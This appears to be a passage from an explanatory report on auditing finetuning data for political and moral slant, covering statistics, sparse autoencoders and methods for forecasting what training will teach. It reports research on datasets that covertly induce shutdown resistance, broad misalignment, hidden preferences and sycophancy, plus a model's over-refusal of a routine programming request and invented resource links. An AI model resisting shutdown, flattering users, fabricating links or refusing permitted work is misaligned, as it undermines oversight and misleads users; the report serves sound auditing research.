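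Testing many topics makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 20 topics at the usual 5% level and the dataset has no slant on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each topic would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to count as slanted. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no slant. The correction makes false alarms less likely but can miss real slants.

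The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually a better choice for an audit, because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the topics it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/20 of 5%, the next with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. The procedure flags the last topic whose p-value is at or below its limit, and every topic before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure flags three topics. Bonferroni would flag only one. People can then read a new sample from the flagged topics before the bank changes anything.

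### The political content of OLMo 2's training data

Ceron and colleagues carried out the largest published analysis of this kind in September 2025. They chose OLMo 2 because its developers had released all its training data. The first training set, Dolma, takes up 22.4 terabytes, so the researchers used reservoir sampling, which goes through the data once and gives every document the same chance of selection. Samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents produced nearly the same results.

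A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including everything non-political. Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones at every stage of training.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Documents labelled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | First training on web text | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
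| Dolmino | Further training on filtered text | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| SFT mix | Supervised finetuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO mix | Preference training | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The sources of left- and right-leaning documents also differed. In Dolmino, highly ranked news outlets supplied 14% of left-leaning documents and 1% of right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 7% and 21%. The two groups framed the same subjects differently too. On climate, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and national sovereignty.

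These counts aren't corrected for the judge's errors, and a correction could change them a lot. Ceron and colleagues tested the judge on 4,434 news articles labelled by people, and it called 14.1% of the neutral ones left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. At those rates, it would have labelled more than 10% of the documents in Dolma left-leaning, but it labelled only about 4%. Its errors must be much rarer on web text, presumably because most neutral web pages are about things like travel or video games.

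Nobody has measured how often the judge finds a lean in neutral documents from the training data. A second test used 171 training documents, but people had already labelled all of them left or right. If the judge's errors on neutral documents favour the left by the same ratio as in the news articles, those errors alone would produce about 2.6 left-leaning labels for each right-leaning one, close to the 2.8 in Dolma. They can't easily explain the much higher ratio in the finetuning data, though. The sources also fit the labels, with *The Guardian* and HuffPost prominent among the left-leaning documents and *National Review* and Townhall among the right-leaning ones. Left-leaning documents probably do outnumber right-leaning ones, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

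Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the model's own views on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue they calculated a stance score,

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. The scores correlated with the model's stances at an average of 0.90. With only eight issues, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The judge was also less accurate at this task, with an average score of 65% on a measure that combines missed and false labels. An earlier study of political content in training data, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), checked a similar Llama model's stance labels on US Supreme Court issues against a human annotator and found a correlation of 0.68.

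The correlation doesn't show which stage of training gave the model its views. The datasets resemble one another on many issues, so each would correlate with the model's views even if only one of them had influenced it. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the political lean forms early, because the correlation was already 0.88 for the first stage and rose only to 0.93 for preference training, but the similarity between the datasets could also explain those figures.

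Experiments give better evidence of causation. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts, after removing text that a classifier flagged as hateful. The models' political leanings generally shifted toward those of the data. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

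## Discovering value patterns nobody listed in advance

Auditors can use a codebook to detect slant only on the questions it contains. The bank's auditor would probably include a question about responsibility for a missed payment, but might not think to ask whether the answers treat saving as a sign of good character, or whether homeowners get warmer replies than tenants. To find such patterns, the auditor needs a method that also proposes the questions.

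### Describing how two sets of texts differ

Most of these methods compare two sets of texts and look for a description that fits one set more often than the other. The bank could compare its own answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts, or its old chat logs with its contractors' answers. In preference data, the natural comparison is between chosen and rejected responses.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind from two models. The first, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each of two sets and suggested a difference between the sets. It repeated this with other samples until it had 60 suggestions. The second model checked each suggestion on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the five that best separated the sets. They tested the system on 54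 pairs of text sets that people had already described. A small GPT-3 alone came close to the human description 7% of the time. Finetuning and the checking step raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

The system also showed that a well-known dataset simply contrasted film reviews with plot summaries. Several research teams had used the dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing, apparently without knowing this.

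Suggestions need to be tested on fresh text, because a long enough search always finds some apparent pattern. In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split each dataset in half, showed the system only one half, and had people test a selection of its findings on the other. The user also gave the system a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, which raised the share of clearly relevant suggestions from 52% to 79%.

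The new system produced 3,296 findings on 675 problems. The researchers picked 21 promising ones for human testing, and 13 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. One was that Donald Trump's speeches on immigrants describe illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Barack Obama's do. The automated estimate of this gap was about twice the human estimate, and the automated estimates were also too high for the other four findings the paper discusses in detail. The size of a discovered pattern, like an LLM judge's counts, therefore needs checking against human labels.

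### Splitting a text into nameable features

Another approach looks for patterns in a model's activations. A single set of activations mixes many concepts together, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to separate them. It turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $a$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$a = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2\, a + b_2$$

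Here $f$ is a simple fixed function and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. Training sets the numbers in $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make $\hat{x}$ an accurate copy while keeping almost every entry of $a$ at zero. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features. A language model names each one by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't.

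Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 65,536 features to analyse datasets. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features were active. The method works whichever model wrote the data, because Llama only processes the text. Subtracting one dataset's feature frequencies from another's shows how the two differ. Counting how often features occur together can reveal links such as the one between warmth and stance B in the bank's answers.

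One of their tests resembled the bank's problem. They hid 10 texts that gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder picked up the links between economics and both the academic tone and conservatism. When the researchers gave a language model the texts and asked for unexpected correlations, it found the planted ones only when the texts were in some orders.

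Jiang and colleagues scored each pair of features with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. A score of 0 means that two features occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that neither occurs without the other. For comments and web text, the researchers looked at pairs that scored above 0.6 and had dissimilar names, which excludes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet".

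That threshold would be too high for the bank. Suppose 30% of its answers about financial trouble are warm and 54% take stance B. Even if every warm answer took stance B, the pair would score only 0.51, because many stance B answers aren't warm. To catch links between common features, the auditor would need a lower threshold, and would then have more false leads to read through.

### What preference labels reward

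In preference data, the auditor also needs to know which differences between responses explain people's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find this out in three steps:

1. They represent each response as an embedding and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then splits the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
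2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis".
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that people choose a response.

The regression is

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is how much more response A has of feature $j$ than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Length is in the formula because people often prefer longer answers, which would otherwise make any feature of long answers look popular. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows whether people tend to choose responses with the feature or avoid them.

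Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets and found that the datasets often reward opposite traits in responses. The table shows how much some of these traits change a response's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a website) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
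| HH-RLHF (an early Anthropic dataset) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A company that mixed LMArena with HH-RLHF would be training its model both to refuse harmful requests and to comply with them.

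The first two steps don't need preference labels, so an auditor can run them before paying annotators. They show which values a model could learn from the labels. If both responses in every pair blame the customer equally, an annotator's choice can't express a view on blame. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions, but PRISM's responses differ mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in the values they express.

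The features are far from a complete account of people's choices. When used to predict those choices, they achieved about two-thirds of a finetuned model's improvement over guessing. Still, in 60% of the cases checked, at least one active feature matched the reason an annotator had given, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues also used one feature to repair the data. They found the LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 1,000 of them. A model trained to score responses then picked the safe answer in 46% of safety tests, up from 9%, where guessing would have given 25%. It did no worse on other tests.

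### Predicting what preference training will amplify

A pattern in the labels is only a hypothesis about what a model will learn. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested such hypotheses by training a model. Their data was Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models.

Their main method groups features that tend to occur together, and separately groups pairs whose responses cover similar ground. For each combination, it then compares chosen and rejected responses. Let $u_{i,m}$ be positive when feature group $m$ appears more in the chosen response of pair $i$, and negative when it appears more in the rejected one. The score for data group $B_k$ is

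$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k \; - \; \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k$$

The subtraction removes differences that appear across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. Bhalla and colleagues kept only scores that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with direct preference optimisation and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the features actually changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second method, which starts from particular kinds of prompts, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.58. Many of its prompt groups made up about 0.1% of the data (equivalent to four examples in the bank's file), which was often too little to change the model noticeably.

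The 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so it only shows that the method can predict which features will become more common in answers to familiar kinds of prompts. Forecasting a shift in a named behaviour, such as how economics answers would change a model's views on prisons, is a separate problem that the test didn't cover.

The researchers work at Goodfire, which has built the method into a commercial product called Silico and so has an interest in the results. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of what they found in Dolci:

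- Many chosen responses go along with harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests.
- On sensitive subjects, the model learned to add links to helpful resources, almost all of which it had made up.
- It began to flatter users who sent nonsensical theories about physics, although general tests of flattery hardly changed.
- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

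Nobody would have listed the last of these in a codebook. The physics result is more worrying for an audit of values because a general test missed the change completely.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried four ways of stopping a model from learning an unwanted feature. Filtering removes examples, or parts of examples, that show the feature. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the feature during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so that the model associates the feature with the instruction. Activation steering pushes the activations towards the feature during training, which leaves less for the weights to learn. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the feature from the training reward.

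To test the methods, researchers planted traits in 5% of the data, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. The methods generally reduced the traits, but removing individual words worked less well for broad traits. An attitude to debt is a broad trait, so deleting a few stern phrases from the bank's answers probably wouldn't remove it.

The results for Dolci's own faults were mixed. Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests. But when the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, others often changed too. Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Filtering out the fan fiction didn't fully work, perhaps because the model's earlier finetuning data contained much more of it.

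### When format and style matter

Some of the patterns that models learn in training have no obvious connection with values. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers assemble a dataset from separate batches, each made for its own purpose. A batch made to teach one behaviour usually has its own format or vocabulary, and the model can learn to associate the behaviour with that format or vocabulary.

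Researchers traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, an open model, to its training data. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding examples. The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 other training examples correct false claims in questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?"

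Murray and colleagues confirmed the second cause by retraining the model. It rejected fewer true claims when they either removed the corrections or added examples that accept true claims. Closed models show similar faults, though outsiders can't check the cause. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

Suppose the short, misspelled questions in the bank's data come mostly from old chat logs, where staff tended to blame the customer, while the well-written ones come from contractors, who tended to blame the bank. The finetuned assistant might then be unfairly harsh with customers who write badly. An auditor who only counted stance A and stance B answers would miss this.

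To find such links, Murray and colleagues had a language model write ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a faulty answer, their tool finds training responses with the same fault and counts how often each prompt description appears with them. The bank could count the same descriptions before training to see which kinds of question go with which kinds of answer.

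Writing style may also affect how strongly a model absorbs a stance. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair were meant to differ in one of ten features, such as moral vocabulary, hedging or first-person narration. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 100 passages at a time, with five runs for each set. Then they measured how much more probable an answer favouring animal welfare was under each model than one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion.

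On the Llama model, nine of the ten features had a statistically significant effect. Moral vocabulary, emotion words and confident claims strengthened the preference for animal welfare, while hedging and concrete sensory detail weakened it. First-person narration made no difference. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text passes on a position when it asserts that position, but not when it only describes a scene.

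If this is right, counting stances can miss part of a slant. The bank's data could contain equal numbers of answers for each stance, but the stance A answers could state flatly what the customer must do, while the stance B answers say the bank "may be able to help".

The evidence is suggestive at best. Both models are small, and only six effects were significant on Mistral. The sets for certainty and hedging make almost the same contrast, so they should have roughly equal and opposite effects. They did on Llama (+0.19 and −0.14), but on Mistral the effects were +0.01 and −0.10. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare test answers were more declarative and the others made more concessions. Finetuning on assertive text could therefore lead a model to favour the pro-welfare answers because of their grammar rather than their position on animal welfare.

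### How far to trust a discovered pattern

A feature's name is only a guess from a few examples. Movva and colleagues test each name by having a language model apply it to 300 new pairs, and they discard it if the results don't correlate with the feature. Even an accurate name can mislead. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability lost far more often, but when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. In addition, 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An auditor who reported the name alone would have misjudged the annotators as hostile to environmentalism, though a model trained on their choices could still learn to avoid the subject.

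Features can also be missing or too narrow. Jiang and colleagues used a Goodfire autoencoder that had no descriptions for about 4,000 of its features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. An autoencoder can split a broad concept such as blame into narrow features, so that blame for late fees and blame for overdrafts each look too rare to matter.

A model may not learn what a reader sees in the data. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, the original Llama model already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of 50 questions. Finetuning on passages full of emotion words lowered its average preference for that answer from 0.77 to 0.66, even though the passages looked like advocacy. Finetuning on passages without emotion words lowered it further, to 0.49.

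It is also unclear whether an auditor needs a sparse autoencoder, because the main text of Bhalla and colleagues' paper doesn't compare using one with having a language model read the data. Goodfire argues that a language model has to guess what training will teach, whereas its own method can measure this directly. But features measured before training are still only a prediction of what the model will learn.

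Existing comparisons mostly favour autoencoders. Movva and colleagues used them to find over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an earlier method based on prompting a language model. Jiang and colleagues found that autoencoders revealed larger differences between datasets than language models did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. However, the advantage was clearest when they compared one model with many others, while most audits compare two sets of texts. They also noticed that language models tended to suggest broader qualities than autoencoders did, and values are usually broad. Both studies date from 2025, and newer language models may do better.

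A language model can read the bank's file cheaply, since 4,000 pairs at 500 tokens each come to only about 2 million tokens. The bank could start by having a language model compare half of the file's answers with the original model's answers to the same questions, and could use a ready-made autoencoder to suggest more patterns. People should read examples of each suggested pattern and decide whether it concerns a value. If it does, the auditor can add it to the codebook and measure it on the other half of the file.

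## Forecasting the effect before training

The bank can find out what its data contains by counting stances, but not what a model will learn from it. Someone who counted the stances in 200 economics answers would not have known to expect a shift in the model's stance on prisons. A forecast is an attempt to predict, before any training, which of the model's behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much.

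### Asking a reader to predict the effect

The simplest method is to read the data and guess its effect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and language models do this. Their collection has 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The examples are meant to look like ordinary training data, but finetuning on each dataset makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

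Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviours a dataset would produce, with trials drawn from 64 datasets in the collection. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets produce several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, was right in 86%.

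The model did better than the researchers, but its 86% score overstates its skill. When it failed to name the behaviour that a dataset was meant to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study also produce. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A careful auditor might do better than the researchers, who spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw only ten examples unless they asked for more.

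Three versions of GPT-5.6 also made predictions for the whole collection. All three were wrong on 20% of the datasets, even though they were given a list of the eight possible behaviours. Without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none matched the intended behaviour. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to read an ordinary company's file, because the researchers deliberately searched for datasets with unexpected effects. But the bank's auditor won't have a list of eight options that includes the right answer.

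The right answer is also less certain than these scores suggest. In an extended collection with 18 behaviours, including climate denial and siding with China, Ye and colleagues finetuned again on 540 datasets. Only 66% produced their intended behaviour a second time. Of those, 96% produced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Some of the guesses marked wrong had therefore described a real effect. Counting any behaviour that a dataset produced as correct reduced the share of these 540 datasets that all three auditors got wrong from 44% to 28%.

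Forecasting would be easier if a dataset had the same effect on every model. Ye and colleagues found the effects on a small Qwen model, then finetuned five other Qwen and Llama models on the same data. The behaviour became more common in all five for 72% of the datasets, and for 53% of the datasets that all three auditors had got wrong.

This suggests that many effects depend more on the data than on the model, but 72% may be too high. The test compared each finetuned model only with its original version, and the researchers later found that ordinary training data could also make some of the behaviours more common. The extended collection uses a stricter rule, which requires a dataset's effect to clearly exceed those seen in 40 models finetuned on random ordinary examples.

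### Learning from earlier training runs

A reader who hasn't seen the results of other finetuning runs has little idea which effects are common. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster that learns from such results. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 cases, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each case, the forecaster estimates the probability that finetuning the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless data would.

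The researchers scored forecasts mainly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. When Chen and colleagues simply asked 17 leading language models for a probability, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

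Their own system splits the problem into parts. One language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A regression then combines four numbers:

$$\Pr(\text{failure appears}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the failure appeared in earlier finetuning runs, and $\gamma$ is the dataset's score for this failure. $B$ is the dataset's highest score for any failure, and $b$ is how often the original model already shows the failure. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ to results from 12 weaker models, then tested the system on five stronger models and on datasets not used in the fitting.

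The regression reached an AUROC of 0.801. It relied much more on $B$ than on $\gamma$, so the best predictor of whether a dataset would cause a particular misbehaviour, such as deception, was how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. The predicted probabilities were less impressive, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for predicting the overall rate of about 22% in every case.

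These results look worse for language models than those of Ye and colleagues, mainly because the task is different. Choosing from a list is easier when the reader knows that the dataset has some effect. Chen and colleagues also included harmless datasets and asked whether a particular effect would occur. The bank's situation is closer to theirs, since its data may have no worrying effect.

The bank can't use this forecaster because it predicts misbehaviour, not moral or political outlook. A version for values would need to be trained on its own set of finetuning results. Accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 cases, and collecting that many would take about 63 finetuning runs if 16 behaviours were measured in each. That is too many runs for one bank but feasible for a company that sells finetuning.

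Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. They tested this indirectly by using the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed moderation. Models trained on the remaining examples gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but in longer simulated conversations the improvement was within the margin of error.

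### Few-shot prompting as a preview

With few-shot prompting, anyone who can prompt the original model can put some training examples in the prompt and see how its answers change. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five random question-and-answer pairs from a dataset and told it that these showed how it had answered before and should answer now. They asked it the same test questions they asked the finetuned models, repeated this with five different sets of examples, and averaged the results.

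On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that finetuning did. On other subjects, they usually shifted answers in the same direction as finetuning, but the shifts were smaller, and the right-leaning examples produced little of the finetuned model's shift on most subjects. When the examples shifted the answers, finetuning tended to shift them further in the same direction, but it sometimes caused a substantial shift even where the examples caused none. A shift in the preview is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the data is safe.

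The preview was least informative about the extreme answers that some finetuned models gave, since putting the same examples in a prompt rarely produced such answers. Graham and colleagues suggest that this is because prompting cannot override a model's safety training.

Graham and colleagues also tried the method on data from two other research groups. One dataset trains a model to claim that it is conscious, which also changes other things the model says about itself. The average rate across the items tested was 27.4% with examples in the prompt and 31.5% after finetuning, so the preview was close. The other dataset was the insecure code that makes models broadly misaligned, but the preview showed no broad misalignment. They count this as consistent with their explanation, but an auditor relying on the preview would get no warning about one of the best-known harmful datasets.

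Describing the implied persona in the prompt is a poor substitute for real examples. In the consciousness test, a prompt that only assigned the persona gave a rate of 82.3%, far above the finetuned model's. In the economics tests, telling the model to be a market-minded economist strongly changed its tone but changed its views less coherently.

The bank would have to choose its examples carefully. Only a quarter of its 4,000 pairs deal with financial trouble, so a random set of five would contain none of them about 24% of the time. Mixed stances are a harder problem, because the economics datasets were one-sided and any five answers showed the slant. If 46% of the bank's answers about financial trouble take stance A, about 43% of random sets of five such answers would contain mostly stance A, even though the data leans slightly the other way. A set of 20 examples, nine of them with stance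 A, would represent the data better, but Graham and colleagues report results only for sets of five.

If the bank tests five different sets of five examples on 500 questions, and each example is 500 tokens long, it would send the model about 6 million tokens of examples. This is about three times the length of its whole dataset, but still cheap.

### Projecting the data onto a trait

Most other forecasting methods use the model's activations, so the auditor needs a model whose weights are available. One such method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy.

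Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. The researcher prompts the model to show the trait, then prompts it to show the opposite. An LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The vector for trait $\tau$ is the difference between the average activations in the two groups of answers:

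$$v_\tau = \bar{h}_\tau^{+} - \bar{h}_\tau^{-}$$

To forecast the effect of a dataset, the auditor has the original model answer every training prompt itself. The forecast compares the activations for these answers with the activations for the dataset's responses, and measures how much of the difference lies along the trait's direction:

$$P_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v_\tau}{\lVert v_\tau \rVert}$$

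Here $x_i$ is a training prompt, $y_i$ is the dataset's response, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's own response and $h$ is the average activation over the response. A positive result means the data shows more of the trait than the model's own responses do. The comparison matters because data that resembles the model's own responses should change the model very little. If the bank's answers are stern but the original model's would have been equally stern, $P_\tau$ is close to zero.

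As with subliminal learning, a difference too small to see in one answer can be clear in the average of many. If the bank's 1,200 model-written answers differed from the original model's by an average of only a tenth of a standard deviation along the "stern" direction, the standard error would be about 0.03 standard deviations, so the difference would be clear.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues give some reason to examine the original model's activations. They extracted vectors for traits such as "evil" from the open model OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of the first stage of training, and these early vectors still changed the finished model's behaviour. Later training therefore seems to adjust existing traits more than it creates new ones.

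But they studied broad traits, and even one of these, humour, had barely become usable by the end of the first stage. Different ways of prompting for the same trait also gave vectors that captured different aspects of it. "Blames customers for missed payments" is much narrower than "evil" and may not have a clean direction. Before relying on such a vector, the bank should add it to the model's activations and check that the answers become sterner without becoming ruder or shorter.

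Even with a good vector, $P_\tau$ is hard to interpret by itself. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) points out that a vector can include a generic component that many datasets share, so a positive $P_\tau$ doesn't guarantee that the trait will increase. One solution is to compare several datasets on the same vector, but this requires finetuning the model on some of them to learn how much the trait changes at a given $P_\tau$.

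### Ranking many values at once

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* instead compares many values on the same dataset. It uses 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity", and 43,960 questions that each involve an implicit choice between two of them. An LLM judge scores how strongly each answer favours either value, and a statistical model turns the scores into a ranking of all 265.

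The forecast for value $k$ is the average projection of the training examples onto that value's vector:

$$\text{forecast}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot v_k$$

For supervised data, $d_i$ can be the difference between the dataset's response and the model's own, as with persona vectors. For preference data, it can be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers ranked the values by forecast and compared this ranking with the changes they measured after training. They also tried computing $d_i$ from the training gradients (the direction in which each example would push the model) and from text embeddings, which don't require access to the model.

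The correlations were positive for most models and datasets, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Activations gave the most consistent forecasts. Text embeddings worked surprisingly well for supervised finetuning on varied data, but failed on a dataset of buggy code that weakened some safety-related values. The text was only about programming, so the change couldn't be predicted from its meaning, while activations predicted it moderately well. The most encouraging result is in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels, which reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for changes during OLMo's preference training, where 1 would mean the order was predicted perfectly.

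Some of this success may come from predicting changes in how often the model refuses requests. For many of the 265 values, refusals are the strongest expression. A model can show respect for "intellectual property rights", for instance, by declining to copy a book. If finetuning makes a model refuse more often, all such values rise together, so a method that predicts only the change in refusals gets much of the ranking right. The researchers wrote a second set of questions designed to avoid refusals. Their forecasts still had some success on these questions, but the values continued to move together, apparently because of a more general shift towards or away from safety. Predicting that shift would be of limited use to the bank, which wants to know whom its assistant will blame.

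The method's forecasts from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from the whole dataset, probably because the values were spread throughout the examples. For the bank, a 1% sample would be 40 pairs, and only about ten of them would deal with financial trouble, so the bank should use all 1,000 pairs that do.

The method's forecast was wrong for one preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training made the model less safe, because even the chosen responses were less safe than what the original model would have written. An auditor should therefore compare chosen responses with the model's own answers as well as with the rejected ones. The method also predicts only the order of the changes, so the bank can't use it to judge whether the largest one will be big enough to matter.

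### Simulating training with an average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that forecasts actual rates of behaviour, which they call Manipulating Data Features. It has three steps:

1. Run every training example through the original model and record the activations at the last token.
2. Average them into one vector for each layer of the model.
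3. Add these vectors to the model's activations while it answers the test questions.

In symbols, for layer $l$,

$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the model's normal activation on a test question, $\tilde{a}^{(l)}$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the average to add. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the failure rate in the earlier regression.) The altered model's answers are the forecast.

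The main test used datasets that give a model a favourite animal, place or leader without mentioning it. Neither GPT-4o nor a keyword search found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often the open-weight model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Original model | After finetuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
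| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The panda and UK forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is far too low, and an auditor relying on it would not have expected the model to name Reagan nearly every time. The New York forecast gets even the direction wrong.

After a control run of finetuning on normal data with no hidden preference, the model named New York only 0.8% of the time. The fall in the New York result therefore probably came from finetuning in general, and the New York data may even have raised the rate slightly compared with the control. Adding an average activation can imitate what is distinctive about a dataset, but apparently not the other effects of training.

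The choice of $\alpha$ is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the forecast. An auditor who hasn't trained the model yet has no outcome to compare the results against, so can't tell which is best. The choice makes a large difference. In a separate test on the Reagan data, the forecast fell from around 20% with $\alpha = 2$ to between 0% and 12% with $\alpha = 3$, because adding too much makes the model produce nonsense.

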